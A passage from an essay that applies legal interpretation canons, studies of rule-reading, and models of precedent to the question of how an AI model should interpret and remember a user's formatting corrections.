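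The same reasoning works when people say what they want in ordinary language. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way listeners take "some of the apples are red" to mean that not all are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Feng and colleagues apply this idea to requests in the method they tested on stored preferences.

Users can also give reasons in language, which they can't do in a reward formula. In the invented example, suppose that users with the narrow aim are four times as likely as those with the broad aim to add "It looks like a machine wrote it". If the user was looking only at an email, that sentence would lower the probability of the broad aim from 30% to about 10%. Four is a guess, but researchers could estimate the real figure by asking people what they meant by their corrections.

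### Experiments that set words against purpose

Researchers have tested how much weight people give to a rule's words and its purpose by writing cases in which the two conflict. For example, a restaurant might ban dogs to stop pets from disturbing customers. A noisy dog violates both the words and the purpose of the rule, and a person who comes in for lunch violates neither. The words and purpose conflict in the cases of a well-behaved guide dog, which violates only the words, and a squawking parrot, which violates only the purpose.

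Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, gave cases like these to 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Both groups rated on a seven-point scale whether the person in each case had broken the rule. Going against the rule's words raised the rating by about 3 points for people and by 2.6 to 4.2 points for the models. Going against its purpose raised the models' ratings by 1.7 to 3.2 points. Half of the cases hadn't been online when the models were trained, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers to those.

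Four newer but smaller models gave similar results. Across different prompts and rating scales, their average ratings correlated closely with people's (median correlation 0.91), and the models gave the words roughly twice as much weight as the purpose.

Time to think seems to make people more literal. Nunes and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which some participants had four seconds to answer. Among them, the share who said the rule was broken rose by 48 percentage points when an act went against the rule's words and by 39 when it went against its purpose. Among participants who had to wait 15 seconds, the increases were 66 and 24 points. These participants also had to justify their answers in writing, which may explain part of the difference.

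Models don't seem to share this tendency. Nunes and colleagues tested five reasoning models at low, medium and high effort. Three showed no detectable change, and the other two, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-OSS, gave slightly more weight to purpose at higher effort. So giving a model more time to consider a correction probably won't make it follow the user's words more closely.

These results show that models can take account of a rule's purpose when it is stated, but the experiments didn't test the hardest part of reading a correction, which is working out its purpose. Each case stated the purpose outright, at a convenient level of detail, so nobody had to decide whether the restaurant owner cared about noise, hygiene or the comfort of one nervous customer. The models also only judged what someone else had done, and Lu and colleagues found that models that choose well between ready-made answers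 often make mistakes when they write their own.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports that people in 15 countries also tended to follow a rule's letter over its spirit, though how strongly they did so varied a lot between countries. The paper suggests that one reason is the need to agree on what a rule means. When two players in a game had to reach the same interpretation without communicating, the incentive to agree made them stick more closely to the literal meaning, since both could see the rule's words but might disagree about its purpose.

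An assistant's memory creates a similar problem when one model writes a note about a correction and another reads it weeks later, unable to ask what the note meant. If the note contains only a guess at the purpose, such as "User wants to sound human", the second model will have to make another guess about how far the correction extends. The note should therefore keep the user's exact words and record the likely purpose separately, marked as a guess.

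## Applying the canons one by one

An assistant that has kept the user's exact words can try to infer more from them using linguistic canons, the maxims lawyers use for reading lists, qualifiers and omissions. Most of these canons concern which features of the output a correction covers. Some also help determine which texts it covers, but only if the user wrote something about that.

### General words after a list

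Under the canon *ejusdem generis* (Latin for "of the same kind"), a general term at the end of a list covers only things like those listed. *Do Linguistic Canons Matter?* (Chen, 2025) finds an early version in Roman law, where a jurist decided that a gift of wine "and all sweet things" included only sweet drinks.

A 2017 case about a sharpened pencil shows how courts use it. A Pittsburgh school policy defined weapons as knives, guns, explosives and several similar things, plus any other "tool, instrument or implement capable of inflicting serious bodily injury". The court held that the pencil wasn't a weapon (Martínez, 2025, *Traditional and Computational Canons*). The listed items had metal blades, fired projectiles or were traditional weapons with no innocent use at school, and a pencil fits none of these descriptions.

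The email correction has the same structure, with two specific things followed by "other formatting". To apply the canon, the model has to decide what bullet points and headings have in common, and there are several candidates:

| What bullet points and headings share | Bold type | Links | Paragraph breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| They label or itemise parts of a text | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
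| They are styling that plain typed text lacks | Banned | Banned, unless typed out as an address | Allowed |
| They divide up the text on the page | Allowed | Allowed | Banned |
| People seldom put them in a short email | Probably banned | Allowed | Allowed |

The third row is absurd, but nothing in the canon rules it out. You need to know what emails look like to see the absurdity. Lloyd (2022) makes this criticism in *Recasting Canons of Interpretation and Construction into “Canonical” Queries*, using the phrase "apples, pears, and other fruit". Apples and pears both grow on trees, so a literal-minded reader would exclude strawberries, even if the people who agreed on the phrase had just been discussing strawberries.

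Lawyers also developed an offshoot of the canon that deals with rank. An English Act of 1571 named deans, parsons, vicars "and others having spiritual promotions", and a court held that it didn't cover bishops, who outrank everyone on the list. The theory was that people who write lists include the highest-ranking things they have in mind. A model that followed this rule might exclude tables from the correction because they are more elaborate than bulleted lists, even though the user wasn't ranking anything.

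So *ejusdem generis* only partly helps. It gives the model a reason to check whether "other formatting" is narrower than it sounds, but whether the phrase includes bold type depends on which common feature the model picks.

### Neighbouring words

*Noscitur a sociis* means roughly that you know a word by its companions. In *Nehme v. SmithKline Beecham* (2003), the Florida Supreme Court considered a law that gave patients longer to sue if "fraud, concealment or intentional misrepresentation" had kept them from discovering an injury. The court held that a doctor who carelessly misses a disease has not concealed it, because the words on either side of "concealment" describe deliberate acts.

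In the email correction, "headings" on its own could include the subject line, and "formatting" could include how the model writes dates and prices. Next to "bullet points", "headings" more naturally means section headings and "formatting" the look of the text, so a model that deleted the subject line would have misread the user. The canon transfers well, but it's hard to imagine a current model needing it here.

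### Things the user didn't mention

Under *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, mentioning one thing implies the exclusion of others. In *Chevron v. Echazabal* (2002), the Supreme Court explained when this inference fails. A federal law said that employers' hiring standards "may include" a requirement that a worker not endanger "other individuals in the workplace". A regulation also let employers turn away people whose disability would endanger only themselves. An appeals court held that Congress had ruled out this second ground for rejection by mentioning only other people.

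The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. "May include" suggested that Congress was giving an example. The inference also works only when people mention two things together so regularly that leaving one out is like "ignoring a twin", and the justices found no such habit here. Finally, the argument had no obvious limit, since it would also bar employers from turning away someone who endangered people outside the workplace.

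Suppose the user had written only "No bullet points". Numbered lists are probably the closest alternative to bullet points, so a legislature that banned only bullet points might well have meant to allow numbered lists. But a user who is only naming what is on the screen hasn't made that choice. The actual correction is easier to interpret, because "or other formatting" shows that the user didn't list everything they wanted to exclude.

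The canon is more useful when a user names a task or an audience. "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", an example from Stephan and colleagues, gives the model no reason to drop emojis from messages to friends. The model should still consider why the user named the boss. A user who has just read a draft email to the boss may only be describing what is on the screen, so the omission of other managers would mean little. *Expressio unius* therefore applies to corrections when the user seems to have chosen a limit, and a model shouldn't use it to find loopholes in a list of features.

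### Words that repeat each other

Under the rule against surplusage, courts presume that every word in a statute has some effect. *O'Connor v. Oakhurst Dairy* (2017), which Lloyd discusses for its missing comma, also involved such an argument. A Maine law denied overtime protection to people doing various kinds of food work, in a list ending with "packing for shipment or distribution". Delivery drivers claimed overtime because they distributed food but didn't pack it. The dairy replied that "shipment" and "distribution" mean the same thing, so "distribution" would add nothing unless it was a separate activity from packing. The court found the text unclear and sided with the drivers, because Maine's courts read wage laws generously towards workers.

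Users often repeat themselves. Bullet points and headings are formatting, so "No formatting" would have been enough. A reader who insists that every sentence adds something will also look for a separate order in "It looks like a machine wrote it". There may be good reasons to drop a stock phrase from the email, but the AI model shouldn't drop it just because the user wrote a second sentence.

The rule gives an even worse result over time. If the user types "no bullet points" again next week, a reader who follows the rule will conclude that the original correction can't have covered next week's email, since otherwise the user wouldn't have needed to repeat it. More likely, the assistant forgot. Repetition strongly suggests that the user cares about the correction, but a model should ignore this canon because repetition is poor evidence of how far the correction reaches.

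### Phrases at the end of a list

Two canons deal with a phrase that follows a list. Under the rule of the last antecedent, the phrase limits only the item just before it, as in the earlier example of the son who mustn't throw a party. Under the series-qualifier canon, it limits every item.

The choice decided *Lockhart v. United States* (2016). A federal law set a ten-year minimum sentence for defendants with earlier state convictions for "aggravated sexual abuse, sexual abuse, or abusive sexual conduct involving a minor or ward". Lockhart's earlier crime was against an adult. The majority applied the rule of the last antecedent, so "involving a minor or ward" limited only "abusive sexual conduct" and the minimum applied. Justice Kagan, dissenting, imagined a friend who hopes to meet "an actor, director, or producer involved with the new Star Wars movie". A listener would understand that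 the actor, too, must be involved with that movie. But Kagan also considered someone who wants to meet a President, a Supreme Court justice or an actor involved with Star Wars. There, "involved with Star Wars" describes only the actor.

The Supreme Court preferred the series-qualifier canon in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021). The case concerned a law on equipment that can "store or produce" telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator". Justice Sotomayor, for the majority, held that the closing phrase applies to both verbs. She compared the law to a teacher's instruction not to "complete or check" graded homework using online homework-help websites, which doesn't forbid students from completing their homework without those websites.

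Justice Alito agreed with the result but not with this use of the canon. Replacing "complete" with "ignore" or "incinerate" leaves the grammar the same, but nobody would read the sentence as allowing students to burn their homework if they don't use a website. Readers understand the original sentence because they know what teachers want.

This matters for corrections because the closing phrase often sets how far the correction applies. A user might write, "No bullet points, headings or bold type in client emails." By the rule of the last antecedent, the user has banned bullet points and headings everywhere and bold type only in client emails, but almost anyone would apply "in client emails" to all three. "No invented figures, typos or bullet points in client emails" has the same grammar, but applying the phrase to all three items would ban invented figures only in client emails, and the user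 presumably doesn't want them anywhere.

Tobia and colleagues found some evidence for Alito's view. They gave people the rule "people may park cars, mopeds, and trucks on weekends", and most applied "on weekends" to all three vehicles. Adding a comma before the phrase made no significant difference. When the researchers replaced the ordinary words with made-up ones, readers no longer showed a clear preference. The series-qualifier canon is therefore a reasonable default for corrections, but a model should abandon it when the user would clearly want part of the list to apply more widely.

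### Canons in opposed pairs

In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn argued that "there are two opposing canons on almost every point", and listed 28 pairs. If that is right, a model could use the canons to justify whatever it was going to do anyway. It is easy to construct examples with corrections:

| Canon | Result | Opposing canon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming one thing excludes others | "No bullet points" permits numbered lists | Some things are only examples | It bans numbered lists too |
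| General words cover only things like those listed | "Other formatting" leaves out bold type | General words must add something to the list | It includes bold type |
| A closing phrase limits the last item | Bullet points are banned everywhere | A closing phrase limits the whole list | Bullet points are banned only in client emails |

Llewellyn concluded that lawyers have to sell a reading by other means, mainly "the good sense of the situation".

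Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner replied that no canon is absolute, and that each can give way to stronger opposing considerations. This is reasonable, but as Lloyd points out, it leaves open how to measure that strength. Hart and Sacks instead thought that a canon shows only that a reading is linguistically possible, and that two possible readings don't contradict each other. Chen objects that such canons would only restate, as rules, results that judges reach through context and good sense.

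Another reply is to test which canons match how people actually read and drop the rest. Chen doubts this can work. To score *ejusdem generis* against a country's laws, researchers would first have to know what each law means, for example whether a ban on drinking "liquor, wine, beer, and other beverages" after midnight covers soft drinks. If a survey can settle that, a court could survey people about the law in dispute and skip the canon. This is a good objection for courts, but it is weaker for an assistant, which can't run a survey before every email and might benefit from a rule of thumb that is usually right.

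### What readers do with the canons

Researchers have now tested some of these canons in three ways. Tobia and colleagues checked whether readers follow a canon without having heard of it. Chen explained canons to people and looked for changes in how they read. Martínez measured how often readers agree with courts that relied on a canon. The table gives the results in that order:

| Canon | Readers who followed it unprompted | Effect of explaining it | Lay readers who agreed with the court |
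|---|---|---|---|
| *Ejusdem generis* | 70% for a law, 62% for a company rule | One shift, probably against the canon | 39% |
| *Noscitur a sociis* | 62% to 88%, depending on the example | None found | A majority |
| *Expressio unius* | 52% for a law, 36% for a company rule | Up to 15 points towards the canon | 82% |
| Last antecedent | A minority | None found | 43% |

The unprompted readings mostly fit common sense. Nearly everyone took "bank" to mean a financial institution when it appeared beside "a savings and loan association". Most people also thought that "gin, bourbon, vodka, rum, and other beverages" excludes orange juice, although for the company rule the majority was small enough that it could be due to chance. The test of *expressio unius* was a ban on entering restaurants with dogs or cats. Among people who read it as a company's rule, 64% thought it also banned some other things,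 such as a pet rabbit. Similarly, a user who bans bullet points would probably object to a numbered list.

Martínez used 180 real disputes in which a judge had claimed to follow a text's plain meaning. In 140 of them, ten for each of 14 canons, the judge had preferred one canon to its opposite. The participants were 2,373 lawyers and 4,533 other people. Each read eight items and answered questions such as whether a law against letting any "horse, mule, cattle, hog, sheep, or goat" run loose applies to a turkey.

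On average, 75% of lay readers and 77% of lawyers agreed on one reading. The courts had chosen the reading most lay people preferred in 139 of the 180 disputes, and the one most lawyers preferred in 143. So Llewellyn's charge is too strong if it means that either canon would do equally well, because most disputes had a favoured reading and judges usually chose it. But readers in the minority didn't realise they were. Lay participants were on average 87% certain of their own reading, and users are probably just as sure that their corrections are clear.

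*Ejusdem generis* did worst, although the rule of the last antecedent did almost as badly among lay readers. Where courts had relied on *ejusdem generis*, only 39% of lay readers' answers and 45% of lawyers' answers matched the court's reading. Where courts instead gave the general words a broad meaning, 87% of lay answers agreed. In one such case, a Virginia court held in 1918 that bread counted among "other family supplies of a perishable nature", although the list before those words named things like meat, milk and oysters.

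These percentages depend heavily on which cases Martínez selected. In every case, the judge found the text clear and thought the canon fitted. That probably explains why *expressio unius* scored 82% here and only 36% with the company rule about dogs and cats. This selection also makes the result for *ejusdem generis* more damaging, because readers rejected the canon even where a judge thought it fitted well.

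The canon probably worked for gin and orange juice because gin, bourbon, vodka and rum belong to an obvious class. The items in litigated lists often don't, and neither do bullet points and headings. The model should therefore probably read "other formatting" broadly and leave out bold type as well. It can keep a link the client needs, since a link takes the reader somewhere and many people wouldn't call it formatting.

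### Telling people about a canon

Chen asked about 1,500 American adults questions about four ambiguous phrases, which appeared either in a law or in an everyday setting. One group got no guidance, and a second was told to give the words their ordinary meaning. A third got that instruction plus a plain-language explanation of a canon, with an example and a warning that the canon doesn't always hold.

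Explaining *expressio unius* had the clearest effect. In the everyday version, a company tells a designer that an animal-feed label must state "the ingredients from which the feed is made". Of the people told to use ordinary meaning, 59% thought the label also had to give the percentage of each ingredient, compared with 44% of those who had read about the canon. In the legal version, reading about the canon lowered this share compared with no guidance, but not compared with the instruction to use ordinary meaning.

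When people were asked whether a tax on "trays, glasses, dishes, or other tableware" covered paper napkins, 51% of those given an explanation of *ejusdem generis* said yes, compared with 39% of those given the ordinary-meaning instruction. This is odd, because the canon would exclude paper napkins if the listed items form a class because people reuse them. But the result is weak evidence, since the explanation had no reliable effect compared with no guidance, and none when the same words appeared in a shop's price notice.

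Explaining the rule of the last antecedent didn't detectably change how people read the wording from *Lockhart*, but changing the setting did. People were much more likely to include crimes against adults when the words came from a sentencing law than when they described a university's count of cases. Explaining *noscitur a sociis* may have had no effect because people were already reading that way. Chen points out more generally that a canon can't change many people's minds if nearly everyone already follows it.

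### Two ways for a model to use them

A model could treat a canon as a prediction of what people usually mean by a certain kind of sentence, but it may not need canons to make that prediction. Martínez gave the same 180 disputes to several models, all now old, without mentioning any canon. GPT-4 matched the lay majority in 140 of them, one more than the judges did. Current models can probably do at least as well, so a developer who wants a model to read corrections as most people would has little to gain from giving it a list of canons.

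The models were much less useful for judging how clear a text was. When asked the same yes-or-no question repeatedly, they gave the same answer about 97% of the time, although on average about a quarter of people disagreed with the majority. So "other formatting" may be ambiguous even if a model always reads it the same way. Predictions improved when the prompt included other disputes and the percentage of people who chose each answer. Someone could try this with corrections by asking users what they meant and giving the model the results as examples.

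The model can instead use a canon as a prompt to consider a reading it would otherwise miss, which Chen calls treating canons as suggestions. In *Echazabal*, the appeals court raised the *expressio unius* reading even though the worker hadn't. The Supreme Court rejected it, but considering it led the judges to examine how much discretion the law gave the agency and what would follow if the inference were sound. On this view, conflicting canons are harmless. The Book of Proverbs advises against answering a fool according to his folly, then advises doing so in the next verse, and a reader can learn something from both verses.

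Lloyd had already proposed rewriting the canons as neutral questions and collecting them in a checklist. Lloyd's version of *ejusdem generis* asks whether the writer meant the general word to be limited by a category that the listed things share, given the context and any other evidence. If the people who wrote "other fruit" had talked about strawberries, the answer is no. Shorter questions would do for corrections:

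- What do the things on the user's list have in common, and did the user mean to stop there?
- If the user named a task or an audience, was that a deliberate limit or a description of the draft on the screen?
- Does a phrase at the end limit the whole list?
- If the user repeated something, is it a new request or just annoyance?

A checklist like this could also do harm. Chen didn't assume that either reading of a phrase was correct, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the people who changed their minds read better or worse afterwards. A model that looks for hidden limits in every correction may find some the user never intended, and start putting headings back into client emails.

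The questions also omit the one that matters most for the client proposal: which texts did the user have in mind when writing "no"? *Expressio unius* doesn't apply because the user named no task or audience, and no phrase at the end limits the list. Tobia and colleagues suggest that courts should recognise a new canon for unspoken limits, but it would only give the model a reason to look for one. To find out whether such a limit excludes the proposal, the model needs evidence from outside the sentence, such as how this user has reacted to other documents.

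## Treating a correction as a precedent, and what happens when corrections accumulate

In the many areas of English law that no statute covers, common-law judges work out how to decide a new dispute from earlier judges' decisions. An assistant could treat the email correction similarly, as a decision about one draft that has some bearing on later drafts.

*Precedent in English Law* (Leggatt, 2024), a lecture by a UK Supreme Court judge, traces the difference between statutes and case law to the 17th-century judge Matthew Hale. A statute has authority because Parliament enacted those particular words. A judgment explains a decision about certain facts and has no official wording in this sense, so later judges may restate its point in better words. Leggatt complains that lawyers increasingly treat a snippet of a judgment like a line of a statute, without looking at how the reasoning relates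 to the facts and the outcome.

The email correction is more like a judgment. The user was reacting to a draft and would probably accept any fair paraphrase of the complaint. An assistant that stores only the words risks making the mistake Leggatt describes.

The philosopher Jeremy Bentham hated law that judges make case by case, and called it "dog law". You wait until the dog does something wrong, "and then beat him for it". People correct AI assistants in roughly the same way. Bentham objected that it is unfair to punish people under a rule they couldn't have known about, but having to rewrite an email isn't much of an injustice to an assistant. The burden falls mainly on the user, who has to read a bad draft first.

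When a user states a general rule, such as "From now on, never use bullet points in anything you write for me," the instruction is much more like a statute than a precedent, and a model should read it that way. The comparison with precedent suits corrections that respond to a particular draft and don't say how far they extend.

### What the user decided

Lawyers divide a judgment into its holding, which binds later courts, and its dicta, which don't. In 1672 Chief Justice Vaughan described a dictum as an opinion not necessary to the judgment. A standard English textbook that Leggatt quotes defines the holding (or *ratio decidendi*) as any ruling on a point of law that the judge treated as a necessary step towards the conclusion.

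The user decided that the heading and bulleted list didn't belong in the draft email. The user didn't need the words "or other formatting" to reject that draft, so what those words imply about tables and bold type is dictum. "It looks like a machine wrote it" matters more here than when we read the correction like a statute, because it gives the reason for the decision.

But a model shouldn't ignore a user's dicta. One traditional argument for discounting a judge's dicta is that judges can decide only the dispute in front of them. That argument doesn't apply to users, who can give whatever orders they like. If the model puts a table in the next version of the email, it can't excuse itself by saying the user had never rejected a table. The distinction between holding and dicta is more useful for judging how confident the model should be about what the user wants, since the user has seen and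 disliked the bullet points but may not have thought about tables.

The legal scholar Arthur Goodhart proposed defining a precedent by the facts the court treated as material and the outcome it reached, rather than by the judge's wording. If the court gave no reasons, Goodhart would count every fact on the record as material unless it was obviously irrelevant, which makes the precedent very narrow. The same approach seems right when a user deletes the bullet points from an email without comment, and it would treat the deletion as a decision about that email and not much else.

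Lücke, a law professor who largely accepts Goodhart's theory, argues that "material" should mean important for justifying the decision. In that sense, the fact that a client will read the email is material because it helps justify the user's complaint, while the day of the week is not.

A later court can avoid a precedent by distinguishing it, which means identifying a significant difference between the two cases that justifies a different result. Judges who dislike a precedent sometimes treat minor differences as significant. Lord Denning once dismissed an earlier ruling as a decision on "the particular facts of the paint shop and nothing else". A model that tends to add headings could easily dismiss the email correction in the same way, so it needs to be careful about which differences it treats as significant.

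### How far a past decision binds

The philosopher John Horty has developed a formal account of this discipline. Mullins (2026), in *Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent*, illustrates it with an imaginary airline. A passenger wants to bring a pet crocodile on board, on a leash or in a cage, and the airline refuses. The court rules that the refusal isn't discrimination because the animal is a safety or hygiene risk. The court has thereby ranked that risk above the animal's restraint.

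The next passenger has an assistance dog, which, like the crocodile, is restrained but still a risk. The crocodile case already settled that the risk matters more than the restraint, so the leash alone can't justify ruling for this passenger. The court can still do so because the dog is an assistance animal, a fact the earlier court never had to weigh.

In Horty's model, a case has a set of factors $X$, a reason $R$ and an outcome $s$. Each factor favours one side. Write $X^{s}$ for the factors that favoured the winner and $X^{\bar s}$ for those that favoured the loser. The case then establishes a ranking:

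$$U <_c V \quad\text{if}\quad U \subseteq X^{\bar s} \ \text{ and } \ R \subseteq V$$

$U$ is a set of factors favouring the losing side and $V$ a set favouring the winning side. In words, the court's reason, alone or with other factors favouring the winner, outweighs any factors that favoured the loser in that case. Under this account, called the reason model, a new decision is permissible if it doesn't reverse a ranking set by an earlier decision.

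The result model ignores the court's reasons and binds less often. It requires the same outcome in a new case with factors $Y$ only if

$$X^{s} \subseteq Y^{s} \quad\text{and}\quad Y^{\bar s} \subseteq X^{\bar s}$$

so everything that helped the earlier winner must be present again, and the other side can have nothing new. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) also mentions a strict model, in which a precedent binds whenever its reason applies. A court using the strict model couldn't distinguish the crocodile case, so the assistance dog would have to stay at home.

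### Three new texts

Suppose the corrected email had four factors favouring plain text: it was for a client, it was formal, it was short, and it had a sales tone. One factor favoured formatting, which was that the email made several separate points, but the user chose plain text. Looking machine-written isn't one of these factors, so the model has to work out which of them made that look matter. Assume it matters because a client will read the email, so the reason for the decision is just "for a client".

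Now the user asks for three more texts:

- A letter to the same client. It is formal and makes several points, but it fills a page and has no sales tone.
- A packing list for the user's own holiday. It is short and has many items, which the user will tick off.
- A formal email telling the client how to install a product. It has twelve steps, which the client must follow in order.

| New text | Strict model | Reason model | Result model |
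|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to the client | Plain text | Plain text | Either |
| Packing list | Either | Either | Either |
| Twelve installation steps | Plain text | Either | Either |

"Either" means that the correction doesn't decide the matter and the assistant should use its ordinary judgement. For a packing list, it would write a list.

The reason model and the result model treat the letter differently. Under the reason model, the assistant should leave out bullet points, because the only argument for them is that the letter makes several points, and the user has already ranked the client above that. Under the result model, the correction doesn't bind the letter, because the letter is longer and isn't selling anything. But by the same logic, the assistant could put bullet points back into the next short, formal email to this client as long as the email had no sales pitch, and most users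 would find that infuriating.

The installation steps show what is wrong with the strict model. Twelve steps written as a paragraph are hard to follow while doing the installation. Under the reason model, the assistant can't justify a list on the ground that the email makes several points, but it can justify one on the ground that the client must follow the steps in order, a need that did not arise in the first email.

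The reason model gives the most sensible answer in all three cases, but we chose the factors, and a different list could change the results. The model is also cruder than a good assistant because it gives each text a single outcome. A person would number the twelve steps and leave the greeting and closing remarks in plain sentences.

It can also be a mistake to treat the absence of a factor as support for the opposite result. The letter has no sales tone, but this isn't a reason to add headings. Mullins makes the same point about trade secrets. Bribing a rival's employee counts against a company, but the absence of a bribe doesn't count in its favour.

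### Choosing the reason

The result in this example depends mostly on choosing "for a client" as the user's reason. If the assistant instead records all four factors together as the reason, then under the reason model the correction no longer rules out bullet points in the letter. Mullins shows that this is a general problem. Courts sometimes reinterpret a precedent by treating facts that the earlier judge never relied on as essential. For example, a court could decide that the assistance dog won only because it was also on a leash. If courts can do this without limit, the reason model becomes equivalent to the result model, and a judge's stated reasons no longer constrain anyone.

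Mullins argues that this kind of reinterpretation is a constrained form of overruling rather than true distinguishing. This seems like the right view for an assistant to take. Once it has recorded that the client was the reason, it shouldn't decide that the sales tone was essential just because that would let it put headings in a letter. It can reasonably revise the record if the user adds headings to two letters by hand.

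According to Leggatt, legal theorists who think of precedents as rules allow a later court to revise one only if the new rule is narrower than the old one and still justifies the original result. An assistant could apply the same conditions when it revises its notes on a user's corrections. Suppose a user rejected the formatting in a short email to a client, and the assistant noted "No formatting in work emails". It could later narrow the note to "No formatting in client emails", but not to "No formatting in long emails", because that rule wouldn't cover the email the user rejected.

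Inferring too broad a reason for a correction does less damage under the reason model than under the strict model. Suppose the assistant wrongly concludes that the user objected to formatting in anything short. Under the strict model, it would then have to turn the packing list into a paragraph. Under the reason model, it could still distinguish the list because the user needs to tick things off.

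### What alignment researchers have done with cases

Developers often try to align models with general principles, such as fairness. Caputo worries that a model will fill in the meaning of such a word from its training data, in ways that are hard to predict, and recommends combining general principles with decided cases, which can make their meaning more specific. For the email correction, a note might pair the principle that messages to clients should sound like the user with the rejected draft and the version the user sent.

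*Case Repositories* (2023) proposes building a large stock of such examples for everyone. As Caputo describes the process, researchers collected legal questions from an online forum and showed experts several ways an AI might respond. One question was about legal strategy for a mobile game company. The experts discussed which response they preferred and what would change their minds, such as learning that many of the players were minors. A language model then varied the details the experts had mentioned to create new versions of each question, and members of the public judged an AI's responses to the new versions.

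These details resemble Horty's factors, and the same process could show which features of a text matter to people who dislike formatting. It would also show what most people think about headings in a client proposal, a decent starting assumption for a new user. When Caputo described the project, nobody had yet used it to train a model.

In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested whether past decisions guide new ones better than written rules do. Participants decided whether to keep or remove comments on three Reddit forums, or rated how toxic social media posts were on a five-point scale. Some worked from the forum's rules or the rating guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases with text most similar to the new one and marked each as a precedent or as not applying. The marked precedents then determined the final decision. Chen and Zhang compared the results with what the forum's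 moderators had done, or with the average rating from people with similar experience of online abuse.

With precedents, people were 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points more accurate in four of the five groups. GPT-4 Turbo, a language model, gained even more in the same four groups, 20.8 to 32.9 points. Precedents made no clear difference in the fifth group, a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a personal conflict. Chen and Zhang suspect this was because the forum's moderators tolerate more borderline comments.

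Precedents helped in those four groups only when they were binding. The participants also gave their own verdicts after looking through the past cases, and were not significantly more accurate than people who had only the rules. They apparently read the precedents, judged correctly which ones applied, and then decided as they liked. The researchers didn't test this with the language model, but the models that Lu and colleagues tested had a similar gap between choosing an answer and writing one. If models behave as the participants did, showing an assistant its old corrections as examples won't be enough. It should first say which ones apply to the new request and then follow them.

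The study was small, though. The largest gain, 23.3 points for people, came from a single batch of ten comments. The method was unpredictable when it used only one or three past cases, and most groups needed between three and ten before accuracy levelled off. A user's first complaint supplies only one case, far fewer than the thousands of past decisions a forum has.

### What makes two cases alike

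Any two texts are alike in many ways. The letter and the rejected email have the same reader, while the packing list and the rejected email are both short. To decide which similarity matters, the assistant seems to need a theory of why the user objected, and it could then apply that theory directly, without the precedent. Chen and Zhang's search doesn't avoid this problem, because it finds texts with similar content and people or models still have to decide which of them apply.

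One reply is that people often agree about particular cases without agreeing on a principle. "Case Repositories" relies on this, and it is plausible for formatting too. Two colleagues might agree that the letter should be plain and the installation steps numbered, although one cares about sounding personal and the other about looking professional. The assistant therefore doesn't have to decide how broadly to state the user's aim. It needs only a rough list of features that might matter, which it can revise as the user accepts or rejects more drafts.

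This reply works better for the tenth correction than for the first. With only one case, the list of features has to come from general knowledge about emails and clients, which was also the starting point for the purposive reading. Courts have the same difficulty. In *Rylands v. Fletcher*, English judges in the 1860s held a landowner liable when water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. Leggatt notes that lawyers have argued ever since about which activities the decision covers and whether it applies only to abnormal uses of land.

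Precedent still constrains the assistant more than a statement of purpose does. If the assistant decides that the user wants to "sound human", it can interpret that phrase to justify many different edits. A record of drafts that the user rejected and accepted leaves less room for interpretation, because any new account of the user's aim has to fit all of those decisions.

### A quick bulleted summary

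Every reaction adds a case to this record. Lord Mansfield, an 18th-century judge, said that precedents "serve to illustrate principles", which run through all the cases. After six or seven reactions, an assistant might notice that a user removes formatting from messages but keeps it in documents that people consult. A later reaction that doesn't fit could be a slip or the first sign of a change.

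The standard version of Horty's model assumes that earlier decisions are consistent, an assumption that users' corrections may not meet. If two precedents conflict, they may require opposite outcomes in a new case. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto explores a version without this assumption, so a contradiction doesn't have to make the whole record useless. *When Precedents Clash* (2024) adds the date of each decision and the court that made it. Most assistants answer to one user, so the date is more useful for them than the court.

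Courts also have much older maxims for conflicting statutes. To test them, suppose that a month after the email correction, the user pastes in a long supplier contract and asks for "a quick bulleted summary". The summary should obviously have bullet points, but it is less clear whether this request should change how the model formats the next client email.

Under one legal maxim, a later law overrides an earlier one, but courts apply it only where the two conflict. Suppose a user asks for no bullet points in client emails and later asks for them in a summary. These requests don't conflict, so the model would use bullets in the summary and still leave them out of client emails. If the model ignored the limit on the maxim, it would treat the later request as a change of mind and put bullets back in the next client email. Storing the user's view on bullet points as a single memory entry would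 lead to the same mistake.

Under another maxim, a specific law prevails over a general one. The request is limited to one task and the correction isn't, so summaries become an exception to the correction. The maxim is more useful when the request comes first. Suppose the user asks in January for all summaries to have bullet points, and complains about the client email in March. If the later statement always prevailed, the summaries would lose their bullets. The specific instruction should survive. The US Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Morton v. Mancari* (1974). A 1934 law gave Native Americans preference for jobs at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, and a 1972 law banned racial discrimination across federal employment. The Court held that the general ban had not repealed the older, more specific preference.

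*Mancari* also relied on the presumption against implied repeal. Courts presume that legislators who want to repeal a law will say so. If two laws can coexist, courts keep both. Plain client emails and bulleted summaries coexist easily. If we treat the correction as a precedent, the two don't even conflict, because the summary is for the user and no client will read it.

The case is harder if the user wants to send the bulleted summary to the client. The assistant should comply and keep ordinary client emails plain, as with a request for a table, but it should also record an exception for summaries. If the user starts asking for bullet points in ordinary client emails too, the correction probably no longer applies.

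The presumption against implied repeal is weaker for users than for legislatures. Legislators have staff who can look up which existing laws a new bill would affect. A user who asks for bullet points in March may not remember complaining about them in February, and few people formally withdraw a complaint about formatting. So an assistant shouldn't wait for the user to explicitly withdraw a correction. Each contrary request should make it less confident that the correction still holds.

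Some laws expire on a date written into them, as the 1994 US ban on assault weapons did after ten years. Corrections almost never include an end date, and a fixed period would be a poor substitute. If corrections lapsed after 90 days, a user who has always hated bullet points would have to complain again, while a user who was worried about one touchy client for a week would get plain emails for three months. Tying expiry to events makes more sense. PersonaMem-v3 (Jiang et al.) treats an interest in a hobby as lasting but lets interests connected with a trip, a purchase or a medical consultation expire when the occasion is over. The email correction mentions no such occasion, and a request for a bulleted summary doesn't suggest that one has ended.

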